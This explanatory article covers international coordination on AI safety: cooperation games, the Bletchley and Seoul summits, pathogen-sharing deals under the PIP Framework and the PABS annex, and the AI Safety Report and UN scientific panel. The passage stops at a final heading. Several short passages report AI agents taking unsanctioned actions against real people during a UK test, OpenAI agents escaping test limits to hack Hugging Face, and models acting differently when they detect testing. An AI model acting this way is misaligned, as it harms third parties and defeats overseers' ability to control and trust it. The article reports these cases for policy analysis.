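# International Coordination on AI Safety: Sharing Research, Setting Standards, Monitoring and Enforcement

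## What problem is international coordination on AI safety meant to solve?

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments to work together to reduce cross-border dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes joint testing of AI models, common rules for the companies that build them, and agreements between states about what those companies may do. States have cooperated on other hazards for much longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports of disease outbreaks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and comparable bodies exist for aviation, finance and trade.

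Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A company or laboratory that trains frontier AI is called a frontier developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) divides the dangers into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons, and malfunction, which ranges from unreliable answers to people losing control of an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

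### Why one country cannot secure itself alone

A government can impose strict rules on every developer in its country and still face models from countries with laxer rules. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it anywhere. A developer that publishes its weights therefore makes the model available worldwide. A thief can also copy weights from a data centre in one country and run them in another, without safety filters or regulatory oversight.

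Cyberattacks already cross borders, and AI makes them easier to mount. In April 2026, two British ministers warned businesses that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by the MP Byrne (2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the rise in reports may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

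Loss of control can also affect people who have no connection to the AI system involved. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, and the UK's is called the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In 10 of those runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The same month, agents belonging to the American developer OpenAI got out of their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Britain had no part in that test, and a House of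 Commons committee chair wrote to the British AI minister afterwards to ask what the episode meant for the UK's own safety rules (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Scholefield and colleagues add two reasons for acting internationally. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance with an agreement will probably require help from several countries. Competing states may also neglect safety to avoid falling behind.

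No country has a dependable technical fix, either. On 29 November 2026, two directors of the UK institute wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (the passage appears in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AI companies now use AI to build their next models, the directors wrote, and there is evidence that this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process will go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, which they call recursive self-improvement. They concluded that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than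 the ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this too.

The letter is a judgement by officials, and no new experiment supports its central forecast. It is consistent with the institute's earlier statement, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A government that tested every domestic model would still not know that those models were safe, and it would know less about foreign ones.

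### Three kinds of shared good

Economists describe problems of this sort with the idea of a public good, which *Framing health and foreign policy* defines as something that is open to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Because people benefit even if they pay nothing, they are tempted to free-ride, and the world ends up with too little of the good. Smith and MacKellar (2007), in *Global public goods and the global health agenda*, found that the idea clearly applies across borders in two areas of health, research and the control of communicable disease. They also complained that people were attaching the label to almost anything that promotes development, and doubted that it had brought in new money. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, have since asked whether the framework helps with AI.

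The idea of a public good is most useful when "AI safety" is split into separate goods, because public goods differ in how countries' efforts combine. Here *q* is one country's effort and *Q* is the protection everyone receives.

In a **total effort** problem, *Q* is the sum of all the *q*s. Antibiotic resistance is roughly this kind of problem, since careless use in any country adds to the resistant bacteria in circulation and restraint slows their growth. An AI example is repairing widely used software before attackers with AI find its flaws, where each flaw that a national team fixes is one fewer for everybody. The usual failure is free-riding, because a country bears the whole burden of its effort but gets only part of the benefit. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of such problems in medicine, notes that states may underinvest in pandemic preparedness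 and disease surveillance if they expect others to pay.

**Weakest participant** (*Q* is the smallest *q*). Eradicating a disease is the standard case. Smallpox is gone because every country stopped it. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are also gone, but work on the third has continued for years. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, attribute this mainly to eradication being a weakest-link problem. Containing dangerous AI models is a similar problem. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models and nine guard them well, a thief will go to the tenth. The fit is imperfect, because a careful country still gains something from its own cyber defences. AI also has far fewer potential weak links than disease eradication, since few countries have a frontier developer, though each publication of powerful weights adds places where something can go wrong.

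**Single best effort** (*Q* is the largest *q*). Once one laboratory develops a working vaccine, no other laboratory has to. Similarly, if one team found and published a reliable way to keep a highly capable model under human control, no other team would need to find one. The difficulties are who pays for the research and whether the team that succeeds shares its results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that AI safety may be underfunded by default and proposed a joint international research project. However, a discovery protects people only where developers adopt it, so safety again depends on the weakest participant. A country can fund excellent research and still be exposed to a foreign developer that ignores the results.

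### When penalties are needed and when assurance is enough

The more each country stands to gain by being careless, the harder it is to get every country to be careful. Suppose two countries, A and B, both have frontier AI developers, and each can either be cautious or cut safety work to move faster. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first and higher numbers being better. The two columns differ only in the payoff a country gets for cutting safety work while the other stays cautious.

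| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A cuts safety, B is cautious | 8, 0 | 4, 0 |
| A is cautious, B cuts safety | 0, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Both cut safety | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma between rivals A and B, a lead over the other is worth a great deal. If B is cautious, A gets 6 for being cautious and 8 for cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 for being cautious and 3 for cutting corners. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 3 when they could each have had 6. Promising to be cautious does not help, because either side gains 2 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

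A penalty above 2 for cheating removes the gain from cheating a cautious partner, and a penalty above 3 makes caution the better choice even against a partner who cheats. These thresholds assume that cheating is always caught. If inspectors catch it only half the time, the penalties have to be twice as large, above 4 and above 6.

In the assurance game, cutting safety alone brings only 4, perhaps because a hastily built model is likely to harm the country that built it. If B is cautious, A now does better by being cautious too, getting 6 instead of 4. If B cuts safety, A still does better by cutting, getting 3 instead of 0. Either outcome can last, depending on what each side expects of the other. Here, A should be cautious if it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to be cautious. Inspections or shared test results could give A the evidence it needs about B, so no penalty is necessary.

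Even when people all want the same outcome, they can find it hard to trust each other to cooperate. Caparrós and Finus describe laboratory experiments on the weakest-link problem in which eight players each choose a number from 1 to 7. If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns 130. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 10, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest choice came close to 1.

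Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group. If the seven other players each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 beats the safe payoff of 70 on average only when there is a better than even chance that all seven choose 7. If they act independently, each must be about 91 per cent likely to do so. With a single partner, 50 per cent would be enough. Governments may well coordinate better than the players did, because they can negotiate and inspect, and because only a few of them are involved in frontier AI. Some changes to the experiment also improved coordination, including financial incentives and letting players exclude others from the group.

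Differences between countries make the problem worse. In the model that Caparrós and Finus use, each country has a level of effort beyond which doing more would cost it more than it gains, and the country with the lowest level determines how well all of them are protected. Reassuring that country does not help, because it is already doing as much as it wants to, so the others have to pay it to do more.

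People disagree about which column describes AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI governance as a choice between keeping to a safety protocol and departing from it, and argues that this choice meets five conditions under which coordination fails, though it offers only informal arguments that two of them are plausible. It also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who observed that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. That suggests the prisoner's dilemma. The UK institute's letter supports the other column, at least for a government that believes it, because winning a race to build the most capable system looks less like a payoff of 8 if nobody can show that safety methods will hold. Research into the dangers can therefore change the incentives, but both governments have to be persuaded. If A still sees a payoff of 8, it will cut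 safety regardless, and B, expecting this, will cut safety too.

### Four functions and two kinds of commitment

International bodies respond to these problems with some mixture of four functions.

- *Sharing research* means passing findings, data and test methods between countries, so that a single best effort reaches everyone. For AI, governments do some of this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter the Network) and a United Nations scientific panel.
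- *Setting standards* means agreeing what careful practice is. Often the result is a technical standard, a written specification of how to make, test or manage something, agreed by a recognised body. Without one, two countries can both believe they are being cautious while doing quite different things.
- *Monitoring* means collecting information on what states or companies do, through their own reports, peer review, audit or inspection. Verification is more demanding: it establishes whether a party keeps an agreement by evidence that does not rest on that party's word. Monitoring and verification supply the assurance that the assurance game requires.
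- *Enforcing* means making a breach costly, through penalties or the loss of some benefit. The prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement, and enforcement needs monitoring to find the breaches.

States can make binding commitments, which create legal duties between them, or non-binding ones, which rest only on political promises. The International Health Regulations, which require states to detect disease threats and report them to the WHO, are binding. Governments can agree to non-binding commitments quickly, but they can also drop them with few consequences. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many AI initiatives so far consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles. In the assurance game, a non-binding promise may be enough if the other side can check it. Even a binding treaty changes little in the prisoner's dilemma unless a state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain.

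### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

Governments began to cooperate in earnest on frontier AI in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced Britain's AI safety institute at the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the opportunities and risks of AI. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the blogger tomsmilton, points out that the signatories included both the United States and China. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises about how they would manage the risks of their most capable models, and a group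 of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, which led to the Network. Neither summit created a legal duty for any state, and the Manchester Compact that Britain wants the G20 to agree in 2027 is still only a proposal.

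## How do countries share dangerous pathogens, and what do they get in return?

Laboratories were sharing influenza viruses through WHO seventy years before the Bletchley summit. For most of that time, the exchange relied on goodwill. Since 2011, part of it has followed access and benefit sharing, an arrangement in which countries provide samples and data in return for vaccines, money or technology. Governments now want to extend this arrangement to every pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but they cannot agree on the terms.

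### From a swab to a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly, and manufacturers need to know months ahead which ones to make a vaccine against. WHO finds out through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories. First, a doctor swabs a patient who has a flu-like illness or a severe chest infection. The swab goes to a National Influenza Centre, where staff check it for influenza and try to grow the virus. They then send a representative subset abroad, as WHO's *Operational Guidance on Sharing Seasonal Influenza viruses* sets out.

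That subset goes to one of WHO's seven current collaborating centres for influenza. Scientists there test how well antibodies against earlier viruses recognise the new one, a process called antigenic characterisation. If the antibodies recognise it poorly, the existing vaccine may not protect people. WHO brings the experts together each February to compare results and recommend strains for the northern winter, and each September for the southern one. *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), issued on 27 February, covers the northern season now under way. Laboratories turn each chosen strain into a candidate vaccine virus, a version that is safe to handle and grows well in a factory, which manufacturers use to make the vaccine.

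Few influenza specimens lead to a candidate vaccine virus. In 2017, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance & Response System*, the network tested about 3.5 million specimens and sent some 40,000, or roughly one in 90, to collaborating centres. The centres characterised about 10,000 viruses, and laboratories developed around 45 candidate vaccine viruses. The network had 144 national centres in 114 countries that year, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISRS) in numbers*, but coverage is uneven. In 2019, only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones sent enough specimens before the vaccine meeting for scientists to identify new variants reliably.

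A country that takes part gets training, test materials, early warning and laboratories that it can also use for other diseases. According to WHO, Nepal's influenza centre became the country's first reference laboratory for COVID-19 testing in January 2020. Participating countries do not automatically get vaccines, however.

### Indonesia stops sending samples

That omission mattered little for seasonal flu, which many poorer countries do not vaccinate against, but it mattered a great deal for H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Richer countries were already placing advance orders for pandemic vaccine, and Indonesia could expect to pay commercial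 prices or go without. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to WHO's network.

Supari based her argument on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states rights over the genetic resources in their territory. Anyone who wants these resources needs the country's informed consent and has to share the benefits on terms both sides accept. Companies had long faced that rule when they collected medicinal plants, and Indonesia applied it to viruses. Critics replied that no one owns a virus and that it threatens everyone. Without fresh samples, scientists abroad could not tell whether H5N1 was becoming better at spreading between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if it had.

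The tactic worked, at least diplomatically. At the World Health Assembly in May 2007, Indonesia and other developing countries attacked the network as unfair, and the Assembly passed a resolution that linked virus sharing to vaccine access for the first time, according to the People's Health Movement (2018), an activist network sympathetic to their case. Talks then took four years, during which the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic gave poorer countries another grievance, because wealthy governments had bought most of the early vaccine supply. A working group settled the text in April 2011 after a week of negotiation (ReliefWeb, *Landmark agreement improves global preparedness for influenza pandemics*, 2011). The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 24 May.

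### The contracts under the PIP Framework

The result, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or any other disease. As an Assembly resolution, it does not bind states as a treaty does, but it includes contracts that bind whoever signs them.

One standard contract governs transfers between laboratories inside the network. Another, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA 2), applies when a virus leaves the network for a company, a university or some other outsider. Under the text that WHO published, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to accept at least two of six commitments:

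- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO.

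WHO may negotiate the two vaccine percentages between 5 and 20. The words "real time" in the vaccine clauses mean that WHO receives its share while production is still going on, so it does not have to wait until other buyers have been supplied. Manufacturers of other products, such as test kits, accept one commitment from a similar list. A recipient may pass the virus only to others who have signed, unless WHO's Director-General makes an exception. Unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration.

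Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual Partnership Contribution. Together they owe half of the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year based on the Framework's figure of about $56.5 million for 2010. Most of the money pays for laboratories, surveillance and planning before a pandemic, and WHO reserves some for responding to one.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the organization has collected $350 million and supported 86 countries. Organizations outside WHO's flu laboratory network have signed more than 100 SMTA 2 contracts. These contracts secure WHO about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO's share would be 440 million, compared with the roughly 78 million donated doses it had to distribute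 in the 2009 pandemic.

Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the Framework the world's only functioning access and benefit sharing system for public health. The Framework has raised money and used it to pay for laboratory work, but its promise of vaccines is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A contract with a manufacturer also does not stop that manufacturer's government from banning exports. India halted most of its COVID-19 vaccine exports in spring 2021, when its own outbreak worsened, and left the international COVAX programme short of doses it had ordered.

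The contracts' second weakness is that they apply to physical material, while a laboratory can now build a vaccine from a genetic sequence, which is a text file. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) explains that member states narrowed the gap in 2019 with an amendment that requires a contract for some indirect uses of the viruses. The amendment did not require companies to sign a contract to receive sequences.

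### The first SARS-CoV-2 genome

None of these contracts applied to the coronavirus behind the Wuhan outbreak, which soon showed how much can be done with a genetic sequence alone. Chinese scientists sequenced the virus within days of getting samples. On 28 December 2019, Lili Ren, a virologist at a state institute in Beijing, submitted a nearly complete genome to GenBank, the US government's public sequence database. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and removed the submission from their queue in January 2020. The public learned of the submission only in 2024, from a committee of the US House of Representatives.

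On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the new coronavirus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished sequencing its genome two days later and informed the authorities. The Associated Press, which obtained internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings, reported in June 2020 that three Chinese government laboratories had also sequenced the virus and that the government withheld the results for more than a week. On 11 January, Zhang gave Edward Holmes, a collaborator in Sydney, permission to release the Shanghai genome, and Holmes posted it on an open website for virologists. Chinese authorities then released their own sequences. They closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January.

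The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, two days after Holmes's post, without needing a sample from China. The week's delay therefore set back vaccines and tests everywhere by a week. It happened because officials wanted to control information about an outbreak, not because of a dispute over benefits, and it is not clear that a promise of vaccine doses would have changed their minds.

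Most later genomes went to GISAID, a database that influenza researchers proposed in 2006 and opened in 2008. Scientists were then withholding H5N1 sequences, often because they feared better-equipped laboratories would publish first. GenBank lets anyone download data anonymously, but GISAID asks users to register under their own names, credit the laboratory that supplied the data, try to collaborate with it and not pass the data on. These terms are a modest form of access and benefit sharing in which the benefit is mostly scientific credit. Laboratories submitted more than 15 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes under them.

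The same conditions have made GISAID contentious. Early in 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to use fully open databases, because restrictions on resharing data made large analyses harder. In 2023, GISAID suspended an international group that had found and analysed Chinese sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan. It accused the group of breaking its terms by publishing ahead of the Chinese team. The group denied this and later regained access. That spring, *Science* reported that other researchers had lost access without a clear explanation and that outsiders knew little about who ran the database. There is also a dispute over who released the first SARS-CoV-2 genome, because GISAID dates its earliest release to 10 January, a day before Holmes's post.

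### Article 12 and the missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement is meant to do for other pathogens what the PIP Framework does for influenza. Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, under which countries are to rapidly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", receive a fair share of what others make from them.

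In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10 per cent, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026) describes these sales as "at cost". The 20 per cent target is nearly double the share of vaccine that the PIP contracts have secured. WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need.

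Article 12 leaves the working details to an annex, and the Agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly has adopted that annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Negotiators had until May 2026 to finish it. Early on, delegations put so many of their own proposals back into the draft that it grew from seven pages to 37, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026). The negotiators met eight times between July 2025 and 1 May 2026 but did not finish, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year.

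The delay comes mostly from a disagreement about when companies' obligations should begin. One side includes the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. They remember that countries in the global South shared coronavirus samples quickly and got vaccines last. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts under which access would come with enforceable duties from the outset. They also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license pandemic products to other manufacturers.

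The European Union leads the other side. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the developing countries' position a "transactional approach" and complained that ideology over the annex is holding the whole Agreement hostage. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that heavy obligations on every user would slow research, burden small companies and push scientists to get pathogens elsewhere. Manufacturers prefer to design their own commitments. In *79th World Health Assembly (WHA79)* (2026), IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, pointed to its members' offers to set products aside.

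Each side brought a full model to the session of 6 to 17 July 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, compares the two models.

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | Countries or regional centres keep control | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
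| How a user gets sequences | Accepts a data agreement first | Chooses among several routes, including open databases |
| When a manufacturer's duties begin | Before access, through a contract with WHO | Not in full at the earliest stages of research |
| What its supporters fear | Poor countries share first and receive last | Users avoid the system or work more slowly |

The July session chose neither model, but the two overlap. Both would connect laboratories in a WHO-coordinated network and give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace where it went. Both also include binding contracts, which seems to contradict the September report in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) that the EU opposes the standard contracts developing countries want. Buder's account suggests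 a narrower dispute, over whether to write complete contracts into the annex or only minimum terms that WHO would later build on with each company. The Assembly's May decision helps the developing countries because it requires negotiators to produce legally binding contracts.

In September, delegates spent a week on more basic matters, including which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should belong to it. They reached no consensus, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found them moving closer together. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of talks on the main Agreement, was brought in for the session of 2 to 13 November. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that the session closed with countries again pledging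 to finish by May 2027. At the start of December 2026, countries therefore still could not sign the Pandemic Agreement. The new deadline falls in the same month as the election of WHO's next leader, and *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* (Patnaik, 2026) expects the campaign to affect the talks.

### Does the bargain slow sharing down?

James Love, who runs Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, agrees with developing countries that benefits should be shared but criticizes tying them to pathogen access. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a country has little leverage when it threatens to withhold a pathogen, because a company can usually get the same pathogen elsewhere. He also argues that restrictions on data hinder scientists who need to work together quickly, and that tracking which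 sequence a company used may be technically impractical. He wants governments to impose the duty to share benefits when a company applies to sell its product, since no manufacturer can avoid that step.

IFPMA (2022) gave industry's one striking example of harm. A manufacturer reportedly lost 40 per cent of its vaccine production capacity in 2021 because it could not use the best influenza strain, which came from a country with an unclear access law. IFPMA did not name the company or the country. An international system with standard terms might replace national laws like this one, so the case is stronger evidence against legal uncertainty than against benefit sharing itself.

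Developing countries answer that nobody will share pathogens reliably without getting something in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan responded to the argument about alternative sources by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful access that others can trace. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, said that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide the material.

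Indonesia is the best evidence for this view, but it is a single case. Countries send tens of thousands of seasonal flu specimens abroad every year without a vaccine contract, so they evidently do share without a guaranteed return when the material is routine and the network gives them something useful. They are more likely to withhold samples of a rare and frightening virus, when the stakes are highest and samples are scarcest.

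The timing of the obligation probably matters more than its existence. Under the PIP Framework, a virus moves between public laboratories on standard terms, and commercial terms are negotiated only when it goes to an outsider. This lets scientists assess the danger before anyone has negotiated over vaccine doses. The arrangement works less well for sequences, which anyone can copy once they are public, so Love's proposal looks stronger for those. But his proposal gives the leverage to governments with large drug markets. The United States, which has the largest, has left WHO, and poorer countries would be relying on the rest to use that leverage on their behalf.

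### Who would hold the samples in AI?

Indonesia could bargain because it had a virus that rich countries needed. Most governments have no comparable material to withhold in AI, because the most capable models belong to a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. A country without a frontier developer could offer electricity and sites for data centres, reports of AI incidents, or access to its market. Market access resembles Love's lever, because a regulator could require developers to share safety test results as a condition of sale. A small country acting alone would risk losing the product, so it would need to act with others or belong to a bloc as large as the EU.

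The federated model also has a counterpart in AI. A developer can keep a model's weights in the developer's own data centre and let a foreign AI safety institute test the model through a controlled connection, much as African countries would keep pathogen data at home and let others use it on agreed terms. In return, the developer could get the institute's expertise and warnings about attacks seen elsewhere. Such a bargain has to be made before the weights are published, because afterwards others can copy them as freely as a virus sequence, and a government that wanted something in exchange has nothing left to bargain with.

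## How is AI safety research shared across borders, and what can rivals safely share?

Scientists who publish a way to make AI models safer usually want others to copy it, so most AI safety research crosses borders like other research, through journals, conferences and websites. Governments also publish reports that summarize the evidence for officials, and they fund work that companies have little reason to pay for. Sharing is harder when the research also shows how to make a model more capable, or how to get dangerous help from one.

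### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a common account of what general-purpose AI can do, how it could cause harm and how well the available safeguards work. The British government commissions and publishes the result, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

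Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations, as AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Because AI changes a lot in a year, they also publish shorter updates between editions.

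### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN record of the meeting. Two members are nevertheless American, and two are Chinese. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

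The panel first met in March and released the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's central finding is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and officials mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere. The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

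Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They may choose the wrong rules if they act now, or be too late if they wait for better evidence. Few countries can gather that evidence themselves. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

The panel assesses evidence and does not tell governments what to do. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs wanted to keep the work from becoming politicised. But the panel comes close to recommending a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists when it calls one "one promising option", and this option favours the panel's own parent body. The founding resolution also bars the panel from assessing military AI, which includes some of the uses that rival states worry about most.

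Other researchers doubt that the panel has demonstrated its independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and has not published members' declarations of interests. They say these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum is not an opponent of the idea, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

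Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This reliance is hard to avoid while outsiders have so little access. Their complaint about how the report handles disagreement is more serious. The panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report includes only a note that no member necessarily endorses every point, with no record of who disagreed about what. UN News' *'The science is here'* quotes the UN Secretary-General telling governments not to wait, but a government that wants to wait could reasonably ask which findings the members disputed.

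The two reports are not independent of each other either, because Bengio leads both, at least three other panel members are authors of the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between reports by entirely separate groups would be.

### What government approval costs and buys

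The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. They help choose the questions it studies, comment on drafts and approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, at a meeting that usually lasts a week or two. Scientists write the text and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
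|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing people | Nominate advisers | Appoint members from the Secretary-General's list | Nominate authors and elect the leadership |
| Who settles the wording | The experts | The members, by broad consensus | Scientists, with governments approving the summary |
| Time between main reports | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Six or seven years |

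The approval meetings take up little of the IPCC's six or seven years, most of which goes on writing and on rounds of review by scientists and governments. The reviews also make the reports hard to fault. An AI panel on that timetable would report too late for many decisions, since work on a report due in July 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. The UN panel notes that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

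Governments can also remove content when they approve a report. The draft of a 2014 IPCC summary included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments cut the figures because some feared the grouping would hurt them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

In return, every government has accepted the summary, so negotiators cannot easily dismiss facts their own side approved, though they can still refuse to act on them. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of global warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the report.

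Line-by-line approval would probably be harder for AI than for climate science, because AI researchers agree with one another less than climate scientists do, as Bengio remarked in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*. Approval by consensus would also give the United States, which voted against appointing the UN panel, a veto over every sentence. That process might block findings about loss of control while letting through findings about who owns the world's AI chips.

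Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the UN panel works, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the panel's report and add footnotes. If governments sat on such a council, they could record their objections without deleting findings, and the review might add weeks rather than years to the process.

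The panel can respond to events because it has no approval stage. On 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the panel released a brief on the incident. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the main finding was that an AI system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Oweke warns that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, the first of which is due by May 2027.

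### Joint priorities, joint money and exchanges between companies

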